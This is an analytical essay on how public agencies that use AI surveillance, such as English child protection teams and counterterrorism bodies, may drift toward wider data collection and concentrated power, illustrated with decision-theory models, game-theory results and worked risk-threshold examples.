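# How AI Surveillance by Harm-Reducing Agencies Could Concentrate Power

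## The claim and its parts

A harm-reducing agency is a public body that exists to reduce some social harm and whose overseers judge it by how far that harm falls. Police forces try to lower crime, children's services to prevent abuse, benefit offices to stop fraud, and interior ministries to avert unrest. One worry about artificial intelligence (AI) in government is that such an agency, through its ordinary work, comes to want more monitoring, more sorting of individuals and less variety in how people behave, and that AI makes all three easier. The result, on this view, would be an apparatus that can serve whoever controls the state, even if nobody intended oppression.

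### From a mandate to an apparatus

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 became law on 29 April 2026 (Davison and Sinclair, 2026, *The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*). It requires councils, police and local health boards in England to set up joint child protection teams, with a target date of 2027 (UK government, *CWSA Policy Summary Notes*). Each team will have at least a social worker, someone from the police, a health professional and a person with experience in education. Its job is to identify "actual or likely significant harm" to children and to act on it quickly. Because this includes likely harm, the team has to use prediction to find some children before anyone has hurt them.

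Abuse mostly happens out of sight, so ministers cannot judge the team by how much of it occurs. They need a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. One candidate is the number of children on protection plans, which according to the notes was nearly 50,000 at the end of March 2025, after falling three years in a row. That number would fall if fewer children came to harm, but also if teams missed more cases or closed plans sooner.

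This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A team under orders to cut the number of plans could end them early without reducing the abuse. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) traces the law to the British economist Charles Goodhart and applies it to people under surveillance. When the authorities treat certain keywords or movements as signs of risk, people learn to avoid them.

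The team will also want more data, for good reasons. Someone who sees only the school's records, or only the police's, can miss abuse that would be plain from the two together. The government gives this as its reason for section 4 of the Act, which requires listed bodies to share information about a child, or about another person in relation to the child, if they think it may help another listed body protect the child or promote the child's welfare. They must do so whether or not the family consents, unless they believe that disclosing the information would harm the child more than withholding it. Section 4 also lets ministers choose a single number to identify each child across many sets of records. Practitioners had told the government that under the earlier law they often felt confident about sharing information only in serious cases, so the new duty should lead them to share it in more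 of the minor ones.

Section 4 does not provide for scoring children. But once the records are held together, scoring is a fairly small technical step. The council and police in Bristol took that step with a database on close to half a million people, as Wilding and Burgess describe in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*.

- A risk score is a number, usually computed from past records, that estimates how likely a person, household or place is to have a bad outcome. A model might give every child in a town a number from 0 to 100, based on school absences, police visits and rent arrears.
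- The threshold is the score above which the agency acts. At 80, say, a social worker calls on the family.
- A false positive is a person or place that the system flags where the harm would not have occurred, such as a family with a score of 85 and no abuse.
- A false negative is a real case that the agency did not flag, such as an abused child with a score of 60 whom nobody visits. Lowering the threshold would catch that child and bring in more of the blameless families.
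- The base rate is the share of the whole population in which the harm occurs. About 1 in 250 children was on a protection plan in 2025, which gives a rough idea of the base rate for abuse but leaves out every child whom the services have not found.

Scores may then change how people live. Parents who learn that missed appointments or frequent house moves raise a child's score have an incentive to avoid both, even when they have a very good reason to move. The agency also gains, because families who behave alike are easier to predict, and an unusual family takes up staff time whether or not anything is wrong. Variance suppression means narrowing a population's range of behaviour in this way, so that outcomes are easier to predict and keep on target.

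By now the council has linked records, an identification number for each child and software that ranks families. The same tools could help someone find tax debtors, undocumented migrants or the organisers of a protest. The duty in section 4 applies only between listed bodies and their contractors, and only for safeguarding and welfare, so using the tools for these other purposes would either need another legal basis or break the law. This is a real obstacle, but how much of this use it would prevent is an empirical question.

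Put generally, the argument has six links, each of which can be true or false:

1. Overseers judge the agency by a proxy, and the agency works to improve the proxy. This is false where professional standards or the law weigh more with staff than the figures do.
2. Work on the proxy makes the agency want more data about more people. This is false where extra data take more time to read than they save.
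3. The agency turns the data into scores for individuals and acts on them. This is false where staff distrust the scores and ignore them.
4. Monitoring and scoring push people towards uniform behaviour. This is false where people do not know about the system, do not care, or find ways round it.
5. The apparatus comes to serve purposes beyond its first one. This is false where law, cost or plain lack of interest keeps it in its place.
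6. The wider use concentrates power, meaning that the ability to coerce or decide shifts towards fewer people, who face fewer checks. This is false where courts, legislatures or rival agencies keep their hold on the system.

The later links do not always depend on the earlier ones. Someone who gains control of a combined database can use it even if nobody ever computed a score from it, and a system that fails to reduce abuse may still work well for finding people. A weak link in the middle therefore makes the full sequence less likely but does not make the database safe.

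### Drift and design

An agency can acquire great powers of surveillance in two ways. One is drift, where the agency expands step by step while pursuing its mandate, as the child protection team might. The other is design, where a ruler builds surveillance to stay in power. Rulers who do this usually aim at preventive repression, which is government action to stop opposition from organising before it can challenge them.

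Writers on the subject do not always distinguish the two. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, uses "authoritarian drift" for the movement of a whole political system towards authoritarian rule, whether or not anyone intended it. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, distinguish authoritarianism as a type of regime from authoritarianism as a set of practices that can appear under any regime. This distinction is useful because an elected council can adopt an authoritarian practice without making its country a dictatorship. By "by design" in their subtitle, they mean the choices of developers, administrators and users, many of whom do not intend to carry out a ruler's plan.

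Drift and design can also combine, as when officials deliberately use a system introduced to reduce harm for political ends. During the covid pandemic, Chinese authorities gave each person a green, yellow or red health code that determined where they could go, with the stated purpose of controlling infection. In 2022, depositors in Henan province tried to travel to protest after a scandal at rural banks, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this episode as the clearest case of political manipulation of the codes. The political aim can also come first, if a ruler who wants surveillance sets it up under a mandate to fight crime or disease because the public will accept it more readily.

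The distinction affects how to weigh evidence. Proof that autocrats buy cameras to prevent protests supports the claim that surveillance concentrates power by design, but it is weak evidence about whether a benefit office or a children's department, left to do its own work, would expand in the same direction.

### Function creep and legibility

Function creep, the spread of a system or its data to purposes beyond the one it was set up for, links an agency's first purpose to others. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper about the concept. His paper *The concept of function creep* (2021) defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper work that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute.

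The definition answers Koops's question of why critics of surveillance call a system's growth "function creep" when they might call it "innovation." Both involve new uses, but in function creep the new use changes the kind of thing the system is, and those responsible do not sufficiently acknowledge the change or open it to the discussion it requires. If a council publicly debates whether to let immigration officers search its child protection records, and votes for it, the decision may be bad, but it is not function creep under this definition. Growth in size alone is not function creep either. A database that covers twice as many children but is still used for child protection may have the same function as before.

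A Danish case fits the concept well. Denmark's police DNA database began in 2000 for investigating homicide, sexual assault and a few other serious crimes, and the police could not register people charged with burglary. That autumn the police on the island of Bornholm, faced with what they called an epidemic of burglaries, found a loophole that let them store unidentified traces from any crime scene. A new laboratory technique could extract a DNA profile from a cigarette butt or a soft-drink bottle. Other districts copied the practice, and in 2005 parliament changed the law to let the police register burglars too. Bøge and Lauritsen (2017), in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, stress that none of this was automatic. They argue that a technology spreads only when people take it up and align the laws, the software and the politicians. The plan to connect Europe's police DNA databases, due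 for completion in 2011, stalled for years because people could not align them. The Bornholm police were trying to solve burglaries, so this is also a case of drift.

Before an agency can score or monitor people, it has to be able to tell them apart. The political scientist James C. Scott uses the word "legibility" for how far a state can count, identify and compare the people it governs. For example, the UK government promises in a press release that the single number for each English child will keep children "always visible to local services". Anastasopoulos and Lian name the nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet as a forerunner, because his "social physics" was meant to make unruly populations administrable through statistics. Unlike the averages Quetelet worked with, a risk score ranks named individuals.

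Scott warned about failure as much as about power. States simplify society to administer it, and the simplified picture then conflicts with local knowledge and with how people actually behave. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a surveillance state can know less even as it measures more, because citizens avoid producing the signals it monitors and officials adjust the statistics to please their superiors. If they are right, more data does not necessarily bring more control, though a state that acts on a false picture can still do its people great harm.

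### What AI changes

Police forces and welfare offices kept files long before AI, but they lacked the staff to read them all. Cameras are cheap, but somebody had to watch the footage. Schneier on Security's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that people can now ask an AI system questions about video in ordinary language and get answers. AI is also being used to process written records. Coventry's council is paying £750,000 to renew a contract with the software company Palantir, whose system transcribes and summarises case notes for social workers, according to Computing's *Coventry Council renews Palantir AI deal despite mounting criticism*. The Disclosure and Barring Service, the British body that decides who may not work with children, now attaches an AI-written summary to each referral, about 1,200 cases a month. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals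 That Decide Who Works With Children*, found no published figure for how accurate the summaries are.

The clearest evidence on price comes from research on anonymous internet accounts. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built an AI agent that searches the web to try to identify who is behind a profile. It costs between $1 and $4 per profile and does in minutes what could take a human investigator hours. The test profiles came largely from people who had openly linked their accounts to their real names. The researchers removed those details, but such people are still easier to find than most, though the point about cost does not depend on that. A skilled investigator would also recognise the clues the agent uses, but ordinary users were protected because no one would pay an investigator to look for them.

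Lower reading costs also let an agency assess more people. Older systems matched structured fields such as names and telephone numbers, and analysts had to sort the material first. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can process reports, transcripts and posts as they are, and Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* warns that this lets agencies profile more people with fewer staff. This makes a considerable difference to a children's department, because so much of its information is in free text. Governments are already working at this scale. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025) notes that in March 2025 the US State Department was reported to have begun using AI to help review the social media of "tens of thousands" of student visa holders.

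AI may also reduce the number of officials. Eichler (2026), in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*, reports that Worcestershire County Council is cutting 22 social care posts and looking to an AI tool to help replace them. Tokson is concerned that a commander with a largely automated police force has fewer people to win over, and fewer who might refuse an order or expose an abuse. He recalls the South Korean soldiers who held back from firing on unarmed people at the National Assembly in 2024. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, see a similar safeguard in civilian offices, where officials with different moral outlooks correct one another and question instructions. They fear that widespread use of AI could reduce that variety, but say this is not inevitable. They argue that AI could make a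 bureaucracy more transparent if people remain accountable and can check the systems.

Cost used to limit monitoring without anyone having to pass a law, and it now does so much less. But none of these examples shows that agencies will monitor more. Worcestershire may simply save money and watch the same families as before. In Coventry and at the barring service, AI summarises and people decide, whereas Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, worry about systems with "no human in the loop". Cheaper monitoring may also be inaccurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone already under suspicion, but think it far less reliable at picking out risky people from millions of others.

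### The kinds of evidence

Formal models describe an agency's goals and costs mathematically and derive what it would choose. They can prove that an agency would want more monitoring under certain assumptions, but they don't show whether any real agency fits them. Simulations run a hypothesized mechanism on a computer, sometimes starting from real crime records. They can show that the mechanism could produce a result, but the size of the result depends partly on settings the researcher chose.

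Randomised trials are the best guide to cause. If researchers randomly choose which social workers see a score, a later difference between the groups probably comes from the score. Trials work well for narrow questions, such as how a score affects decisions in one place over a year or two. They are a poor way to study function creep, because it can take a decade and nobody can assign governments at random. Before-and-after studies can follow a real system for longer, but their results may reflect a new budget or a public scandal that arrived at the same time as the software.

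Case reports by journalists, auditors and courts can reveal what happened inside an agency, including uses that nobody planned, and one good report can prove that a link has held somewhere. Such reports cannot establish how often a link holds, because few of them cover agencies that bought a system and kept it within bounds. Procurement data from China record what the police bought, where and when, so researchers can compare purchases with unrest nearby. A contract is much better evidence of what officials wanted and paid for than of whether the system worked, and in an authoritarian state it is more relevant to design than to drift.

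Researchers compare regimes to see whether the same features appear in democracies and autocracies. The cases are few and differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what caused what. Sania and colleagues compare six systems in six countries, chosen partly because enough public information existed in English. They acknowledge that public sources on covert systems leave gaps.

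## Models of why an agency wants more monitoring

An agency can want more data about more people without ambition, malice or any change in its mandate. This follows from elementary decision theory if the agency gets the data free and any harm from being watched falls on someone else. The result may not hold once the people being watched can react, and in one model the government itself does better when the law limits its surveillance.

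### Free information

Suppose a children's department is responsible for 1,000 families, and in 100 of them an adult is abusing a child. That rate is far higher than any real town's and was chosen to keep the numbers easy. The department can visit a family or leave it alone. It loses 100 points for each missed case, 20 for each needless visit, and none for a right decision. If the department knows nothing about individual families, it has to treat them all the same. Visiting everyone would mean 900 needless visits and a loss of 18,000 points, while visiting no one would mean a loss of 10,000, so it visits no one.

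Now the schools offer their records for free. The records flag 80 of the 100 families with abuse and 180 of the other 900. If the department visits the flagged families, it makes 180 needless visits (3,600 points) and misses 20 cases (2,000 points). The total falls from 10,000 to 5,600.

Bad records would not have made things worse. Suppose they had flagged 55 of the families with abuse and 405 of the others. Visiting those families would lose 8,100 points and save only 5,500, so the department would ignore the flags and stay at 10,000. The general proof works the same way. Whatever the data show, the department can still do what it would have done without them, and it does something else only where it expects a better result. Averaged over everything the data might show, its expected payoff is therefore at least as high as it would be without them.

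The British statistician I. J. Good published this proof in 1967. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, according to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024). In the early 1950s, the American statistician David Blackwell compared sources of data. His theorem, as stated in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that if one source is a noisy version of another, every decision-maker who handles probabilities correctly will like the cleaner source at least as much, whatever the stakes. A redacted file is a noisy version of the full one, so on these assumptions an agency never prefers the redacted file.

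Suppose the police then offer records that are as accurate as the schools', with independent errors. The department now does best by visiting only the 100 families that both sources flag, which lowers its total to 4,320. But families also lose something when officials hold their records. If that loss is 3 points per family for each source, it comes to 3,000 points per source. The school records are still worth having because they save 4,400 points, but the police records are not, because they save only another 1,280.

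A decision-maker responsible for the families' loss as well as the abuse would stop after the school records. The department isn't responsible for that loss, so it takes both sets of records, and it would take a third and a fourth too, because another free source never leaves it worse off by its own measure. Any limit has to come from outside, through a law, a budget, or overseers who hold the department responsible for what the families lose.

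The proof assumes that finding something out changes nothing except what the decision-maker knows. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes cases where this assumption fails, such as a reader who would rather not learn who the villain is before starting a crime novel. The assumption often fails for monitoring too. Parents who know that teachers report bruises may keep a bruised child at home, so the department learns less and fewer adults see the child. The economist Jean Tirole has modelled how ordinary citizens react to being scored, but the reaction is probably strongest in people who have a plot to hide.

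### Dragu's antiterrorist agency

Dragu (2011), in *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?*, modelled such a case as a game between an antiterrorist agency and a terrorist organisation. The agency chooses how much effort to put into detection, and the terrorists choose how much to put into preparing an attack. The two efforts together determine the probability that an attack succeeds. The agency wants to avoid an attack, the terrorists want one, and both want to keep their own effort low.

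The law sets the level of privacy protection in advance, so neither player chooses it. It affects the game through the players' costs. According to a reader's summary of the paper, *Tiberiu Dragu. 2010. Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?* (2011), the model assumes that more privacy raises the agency's cost of each extra unit of detection and lowers the terrorists' cost of each extra unit of preparation. In equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own effort.

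The model has two main results. First, reducing privacy does not necessarily reduce the risk of an attack. Second, although the agency's purpose is to prevent attacks, it prefers less privacy in every case, even where this makes an attack more likely.

Dragu's later paper, *The Moral Hazard of Terrorism Prevention* (2017), analyzes a closely related game. The protections in it are for free speech, and they directly affect only how hard it is for the terrorists to plot. The agency works harder when it expects more plotting, and the terrorists plot less when they expect more detection. If parliament cuts the protections, plotting becomes harder, so the terrorists do less of it. The agency then has less to look for and reduces its effort too. An attack can become more or less likely, depending on whether the drop in plotting or the drop in detection has the larger effect.

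In Dragu's worked example, the probability of an attack is the terrorists' effort multiplied by one minus the agency's effort. The agency's payoff is 1 minus the probability of an attack, minus half the square of its effort. The terrorists' effort reduces their payoff by half its square multiplied by (1 − f), where f is the level of protection on a scale with no natural zero. Dragu works through the game for f = 0 and f = −2. The row for f = 0.8 applies the same formulas to a society with stronger protections.

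| Level of protection (f) | Effort of each side | Probability of attack | Agency's cost of effort | Agency's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 14% | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| −2 | 0.25 | 19% | 0.03 | 0.78 |

When protection falls from 0.8 to 0, an attack becomes nearly twice as likely, but the agency is still better off because it loses 0.11 points from the extra risk and saves 0.22 on effort. Cutting protection further, to −2, lowers the risk again, though not to its original level. Each cut benefits the agency, but whether it also benefits the public depends on the level of protection beforehand.

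The general reason is the envelope theorem. The agency has already chosen its best level of effort, so a small change in that effort leaves it about as well off as before. The remaining effect is that terrorists plot less when protections fall, which is always good for the agency. In the 2011 game, the agency also gains because weaker privacy makes its own detection work easier.

The result depends on assuming that the agency wants to limit its own effort and gives no weight to anyone's privacy. If it didn't mind effort, it would care only about attacks and would have no reason to welcome a change that made them more likely. It would also stop asking for cuts to privacy if it gave enough weight to the public's loss. The assumption about effort may not fit a real agency well, since agencies usually have fixed budgets and cannot keep what they save. Managers might move the spare officers to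 other plots, which would give the public more of the benefit. Still, most organisations prefer easier work to harder work, and Dragu points out that governments rely on this agency's expertise when they decide how much privacy to allow.

The 2017 paper then adds a second period, in which parliament cuts free speech protections only if an attack has succeeded. Fewer protections would make the second period easier for the agency, so it now loses about 0.84 points from an attack instead of 1. If protection starts at 0 and would fall to −2, the agency's effort in the first period drops from 0.50 to about 0.45, the terrorists' effort rises to about 0.53, and the probability of an attack rises from 25% to about 29%. The agency works less hard because it takes into account that failure brings new powers, even if nobody in the agency hopes for an attack.

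### Legal limits that raise security

The public does nothing in Dragu's game, although many investigations depend on what neighbours, relatives and colleagues are willing to report. *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism* (Dragu and Polborn, 2014) includes them in its model. An elected executive chooses how much repressive counterterrorism to carry out, such as ethnic profiling or coercive interrogation. A community whose members might know of a plot chooses how much to help. A voter sees only whether an attack took place, then decides whether to re-elect the executive. More repression makes the community care less about preventing attacks, so it helps less.

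Counterterrorism is mostly secret, so the community responds to the level of repression it expects. Even if the executive knows that repression drives people away, it gains no extra help by quietly holding back, because no one would notice. It therefore raises repression until the direct drawbacks of a little more would equal the direct benefits. The community foresees this and withholds its help.

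Stronger pressure from voters can make an attack more likely. An executive who stands to lose office after an attack uses more repression, because that is the tool the executive controls, and the community then cooperates even less. Dragu and Polborn derive the exact condition under which the risk of an attack rises as a result. The condition is easier to meet when repression does little to stop attacks directly, when the community's help does a lot to stop them, and when repression badly damages goodwill.

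A publicly known legal limit solves the problem if it is set slightly below the level of repression the executive would choose. The executive loses almost nothing by giving up that last bit of repression, since its benefits and drawbacks were about equal, and the community helps more because it can be sure of the limit. The executive ends up better off by its own standards, and also on a measure that excludes re-election and counts only attacks and the cost of preventing them. If the limit is also adjusted optimally when voters demand more security, this pressure no longer makes attacks more likely. A very strict limit could still do harm, because the proof covers only a range of limits below the executive's preferred level.

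This result depends on the assumptions that repression makes people less willing to cooperate with the government and that secrecy prevents the government from promising restraint. Dragu and Polborn support the first with surveys of Muslim communities in the United States and Britain, which found that people's willingness to help depended mainly on whether they saw counterterrorism as legitimate. On the second, they show that the result still holds if the community has an imperfect view of what the executive is doing. If people could see the policy clearly and at once, a sensible executive would restrain itself to win their help, and the law would add little.

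The same argument could apply to child protection. A department relies on parents who ask for help, and on doctors and neighbours who pass on their concerns. If parents believe that any admission of difficulty goes into a database and may count against them later, some will stop asking. The department might then find more abuse under a firm legal limit on its use of the data than it would if it could use the data freely. But once it held the data, it would still be tempted to break the limit in each case. Dragu and Polborn note the same temptation in their executive, which has reason to erode limits that it benefits from.

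### Cheaper technology and preventive repression

*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu 2020) models an authoritarian government that wants to stay in power, so it deals more with deliberate efforts to hold power than with a gradual, unintended build-up of it. The government chooses how much preventive repression to carry out, and an opposition group chooses how hard to organise. The government falls only if it fails to stop the group early and the group's campaign then succeeds. Better technology makes repression easier, because officials can search messages and track telephones, but it also makes organising easier.

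In every version of the model, the government represses more and is more likely to stop the opposition before it can mobilise. When technology helps the government, the government represses more because repression is easier. When technology helps only the opposition, the government expects more organising and represses more in response.

As technology improves, the government's risk of falling can first rise and then drop. In an example from Dragu and Lupu, a single number, t, stands for the level of technology. The probability that the government falls is about 18% when t is 0.2, about 32% when t is 0.58, and 8% when t is 2. Early improvements mostly help people to organise. Later, the opposition expects so much repression that it tries less hard, so the government benefits from both the repression and the weaker opposition. The turning point comes from the model's formulas and cannot be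 matched to a year or a technology. But the model does imply that even where telephones and social media once helped protesters, further advances could help the government.

The result depends on the two sides wanting exactly opposite things, so that anything that helps the opposition gives the government a reason to repress. Most families' aims are not exactly opposed to those of a children's department. Unlike in Dragu and Polborn's model, repression here also never turns neutral people into opponents or makes them withhold help. Dragu and Lupu do point out another drawback of repression, without modelling it, which is that a ruler who silences everyone can no longer tell how much support he has. They suggest that the Chinese government deals with this by letting people criticise some policies online while censoring posts that might bring them together.

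Legal constraints make repression harder, so Dragu and Lupu infer from their model that effective constraints would reduce preventive repression and increase open dissent. This fits with the children's department, where the limit on monitoring also had to come from outside. But an authoritarian government usually controls the courts that would enforce such constraints.

### Unequal blame for misses and false alarms

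The example counted 100 points of harm to society for each case the children's department missed and 20 for each needless visit. The consequences for the department itself may be quite different. When a child dies after social workers have closed the case, there is an identifiable victim and often a file that records what the agency knew. An inquiry can use the file to identify the decision that would have saved the child. A needless investigation may seriously harm a family, but the family can't prove that the child would have been safe without it. Confidentiality usually keeps such cases out of the newspapers, and because the harm is spread over many households, even a large number of cases seldom gets news coverage.

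Governments have a similar reason to fear visible failures. Dragu and Polborn cite work by Gassebner and colleagues on more than 800 elections in 115 countries between 1968 and 2002. A terrorist attack with no deaths or injuries raised the probability of a change of government by 1.3%, while an attack with at least one casualty raised it by 20.3%. No comparable figure exists for how much searching the wrong homes hurts a government in elections, and one would be hard to produce because nobody counts the harmless people who come under suspicion.

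The best measured evidence from child protection is American. *Government Reactions to Tragedy* (Heath, 2023) used newspaper archives to identify maltreatment deaths reported between 1999 and 2019, and compared child protection agencies before and after a death with agencies that had not yet had one. Removals of children from their families rose by 19% after highly publicised deaths, but Heath detected no reaction to less publicised ones. If agencies were reacting only because a death showed they had underestimated the danger, removals should have risen by a similar amount after less publicised deaths. The comparison is imperfect because the press may give more space to deaths that reveal the worst failures, which would also justify the largest changes.

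Something similar happened in England after the death of a toddler known as Baby P. After the trial ended in November 2008, councils began to ask the courts for many more care orders, which place a child in a council's care. Community Care's *Cafcass*, using figures from Cafcass, the body that represents children in the family courts, reports 739 applications in March 2009, 37.5% more than a year earlier and a record at the time. Applications for the whole of 2009–10 were 34% higher than the year before, according to Family Law's *Care applications continue to rise* (2010). The increase persisted. Local Government Lawyer's *Care applications up 70% since Baby P but major variations among councils* records a rise from 5.9 to 9.7 applications per 10,000 children since 2008–09, which Cafcass attributed to changes in thresholds or policy.

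NFER's *The impact of the Baby Peter case on applications for care orders* finds clear evidence that applications rose after the case became public. How much of the rise was due to the publicity is less clear, because a recession began at about the same time. Carson (2009) reported that the authorities could not tell whether the recession was also increasing abuse and neglect. The extra applications may also have been justified. When Cafcass published the March 2009 figures, its head said that the courts nearly always upheld the applications because the evidence was so strong. If so, councils may have been intervening too little before the case, and the scandal corrected this. But a court's agreement is weak evidence that an order was needed, since judges see the same news coverage and also have reason to fear public blame for failing to protect a child.

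These studies measure intervention, so explaining monitoring takes another argument. An agency that suffers much more from misses will act on weaker suspicions, but that alone doesn't give it a use for data. If needless visits did the children's department no harm and it had enough staff, it would visit all 1,000 families and need no records. It wants records because it is short of staff. If it could make only 100 visits, it would find 10 of the 100 families with abuse by choosing at random, about 31 with the school records, and 64 with the school and police records together. The demand for data therefore comes from fear of a miss combined with a shortage of staff.

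New data also bring a new risk of blame. If a child dies and the warning was in a database that nobody had searched, the agency looks worse than if it had never held the information, so a cautious manager might prefer not to have it. But the manager may not have a choice, because the public and the press often ask for new rules after a death, and a new law can require agencies to share records. *Media coverage of agency-related child maltreatment fatalities*, a study of American states over three years, found an association between heavy news coverage and new child welfare laws.

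### Budgets, attention and reluctance

So far this section has treated data as free, but a real agency has to pay for the database and for people to read what is in it. A limited budget is the most obvious objection to the idea that an agency has no stopping point, but its effect depends on which staff are short. A shortage of social workers makes data more valuable because the agency has to choose more carefully where to send them, as the department with 100 visits showed, whereas a shortage of analysts makes data less valuable because records go unread. AI reduces the need for analysts much more than the need for social workers to make visits, so it removes the shortage that used to limit monitoring while the shortage that encourages monitoring remains.

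Even data that somebody reads can do harm if the reader uses them badly. Good's proof and Blackwell's theorem both assume that the decision-maker uses each piece of information as well as possible. Suppose a nervous manager instead orders a visit to every family with a flag in either set of records. With the school records alone, the total loss was 5,600 points. Adding the police records cuts the misses from 20 to 4 but raises the needless visits from 180 to 324, so the total rises to 6,880. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that, in general, better data can hurt under a fixed rule if and only if the rule's expected loss is not a concave function of the probabilities. Concave here means that spreading the probabilities out, as better data do, never raises the average loss.

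This objection shows that more data may be bad for the public, but not that the agency will refuse it. If the nervous manager receives only 5 points of blame for a needless visit, the police records reduce the manager's own total from 2,900 to 2,020. The manager will want the records, even though they make things worse by society's measure. The agency in Dragu's model likewise welcomed a cut in protections that made an attack more likely. In both cases the agency does not count some of the harm to the public, and neither result depends on officials misunderstanding their own interests.

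Budgets can also change, and agencies have some say in them. The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that heads of agencies try to maximise their budgets, because pay, prestige and power tend to grow with them. The agency knows what its work really costs and the legislature does not, so the agency can offer a large programme that the legislature must accept or reject as a whole. Suppose that the first inspection is worth 100 to the legislature, each further one is worth 1 less than the last, and each costs 60. The legislature would do best to buy about 40 inspections. Niskanen's agency gets it to pay for about 80, at which point the programme's total cost equals its total value. If this is right, a budget slows the growth of monitoring less than it seems to, because an agency that wants a new system will also ask for the money to run it.

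The political scientist James Q. Wilson disagreed. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he drew on many cases of agencies turning down new work to argue that their leaders often care more about autonomy than size. They want a task they know how to do, with few rivals and few outsiders who can interfere. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the FBI out of drug enforcement, even though it could have brought a larger budget, partly because he feared it would corrupt his agents. Wilson studied what officials did, while Niskanen relied on assumptions about what they want, which is a good reason to prefer Wilson's account when considering any particular agency. However, his cases cannot show how common such refusals are.

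Wilson's argument counts against function creep more than against monitoring itself. A police force that refuses to take on immigration work may still want every available record about burglars, because better data on its present task don't threaten its autonomy. Sharing data with other agencies can threaten it, because outsiders can then see what staff knew and when. English practitioners held back from sharing except in serious cases, and the government responded with the duty to share in section 4 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act. Practitioners' reluctance limited the flow of records only while the law left the choice to them.

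## Risk thresholds, rare events and false alarms

The more weight an agency gives to missed cases relative to false alarms, the weaker the suspicion it will act on, and the exact level of risk at which it should step in can be calculated from those weights. A search for something very rare also turns up mostly innocent people, which some political scientists regard as a permanent limit on AI surveillance.

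### The cost-minimising threshold

Suppose a score gives the true probability, p, that a person is a real case. Flagging the person is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of a false positive. If the agency leaves the person alone, the expected cost is p × c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of a false negative. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

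p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule for machine learning. The threshold for acting depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is much worse, the agency should often act on people who are probably harmless. In Elkan's example, a bank may likewise sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

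In an invented town of 100,000 people, a score puts 1,000 people at a 20% risk of doing some serious harm, 9,000 at 5% and 90,000 at 0.2%. On average, 830 will be real cases: 200 from the first group, 450 from the second and 180 from the third. A needless intervention counts as a loss of 20 points and a missed case as a loss of 99, so the threshold is 20/119, or about 17%, and the agency flags only the 1,000 people at highest risk.

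If the agency bears only 1 of the 20 points of harm from a false alarm, because the rest falls on the people it wrongly investigates, its threshold drops to 1/100 and it flags 10,000 people. If a scandal then raises the weight of a miss to 999 points, the threshold drops to 1/1,000 and the agency flags the whole town.

| Cost of a false positive and of a miss, as the agency counts them | Threshold | People flagged | True flags | False flags | Missed cases |
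|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 99 | 17% | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 630 |
| 1 and 99 | 1% | 10,000 | 650 | 9,350 | 180 |
| 1 and 999 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 830 | 99,170 | 0 |

The people and their scores are the same in every row. Either change alone would have led the agency to flag 10,000 people, and both together led it to flag everyone. At the original costs of 20 and 99, flagging 1,000 people gives a total loss of 78,370 points, slightly less than the 82,170 from flagging nobody. Flagging 10,000 raises the loss to 204,820, and flagging everyone raises it to nearly 2 million.

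The example also assumes that a correct flag prevents all of the harm. Elkan's full rule can account for losses that occur even when a decision is correct. If an intervention prevents only a third of the harm, a correct flag saves 33 points instead of 99, the threshold rises to about 38%, and the agency should flag nobody. An agency that overestimates how much its visits help will therefore make too many.

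The scores must also be accurate as probabilities. In a medical example from *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026), a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for flagging a patient is a 33% risk. An overconfident model estimates a true risk of 40% as 23%, so the doctor misses patients above the threshold.

### Who sets the costs

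*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) treats the ratio as a policy choice for the system's stakeholders, and warns that if they don't choose one, the algorithm will necessarily have one built in, which may defy common sense. Software left at a 50% threshold, for instance, gives equal weight to a murder and a needless night in custody.

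Philadelphia's probation department chose to count a murder or attempted murder by someone on probation or parole as ten times as bad as imprisoning someone needlessly, which puts the risk threshold at 1/11, or about 9%. In *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, Seed (2009) checked a forecasting model that was meant to follow this ratio. Among 33,190 people, 348 went on to kill or try to kill someone. The model missed 198 of them and wrongly flagged 2,193 other people. Counting each false positive as 1 and each miss as 10, the model's errors add up to 4,173, more than the 3,480 that would have resulted from flagging nobody.

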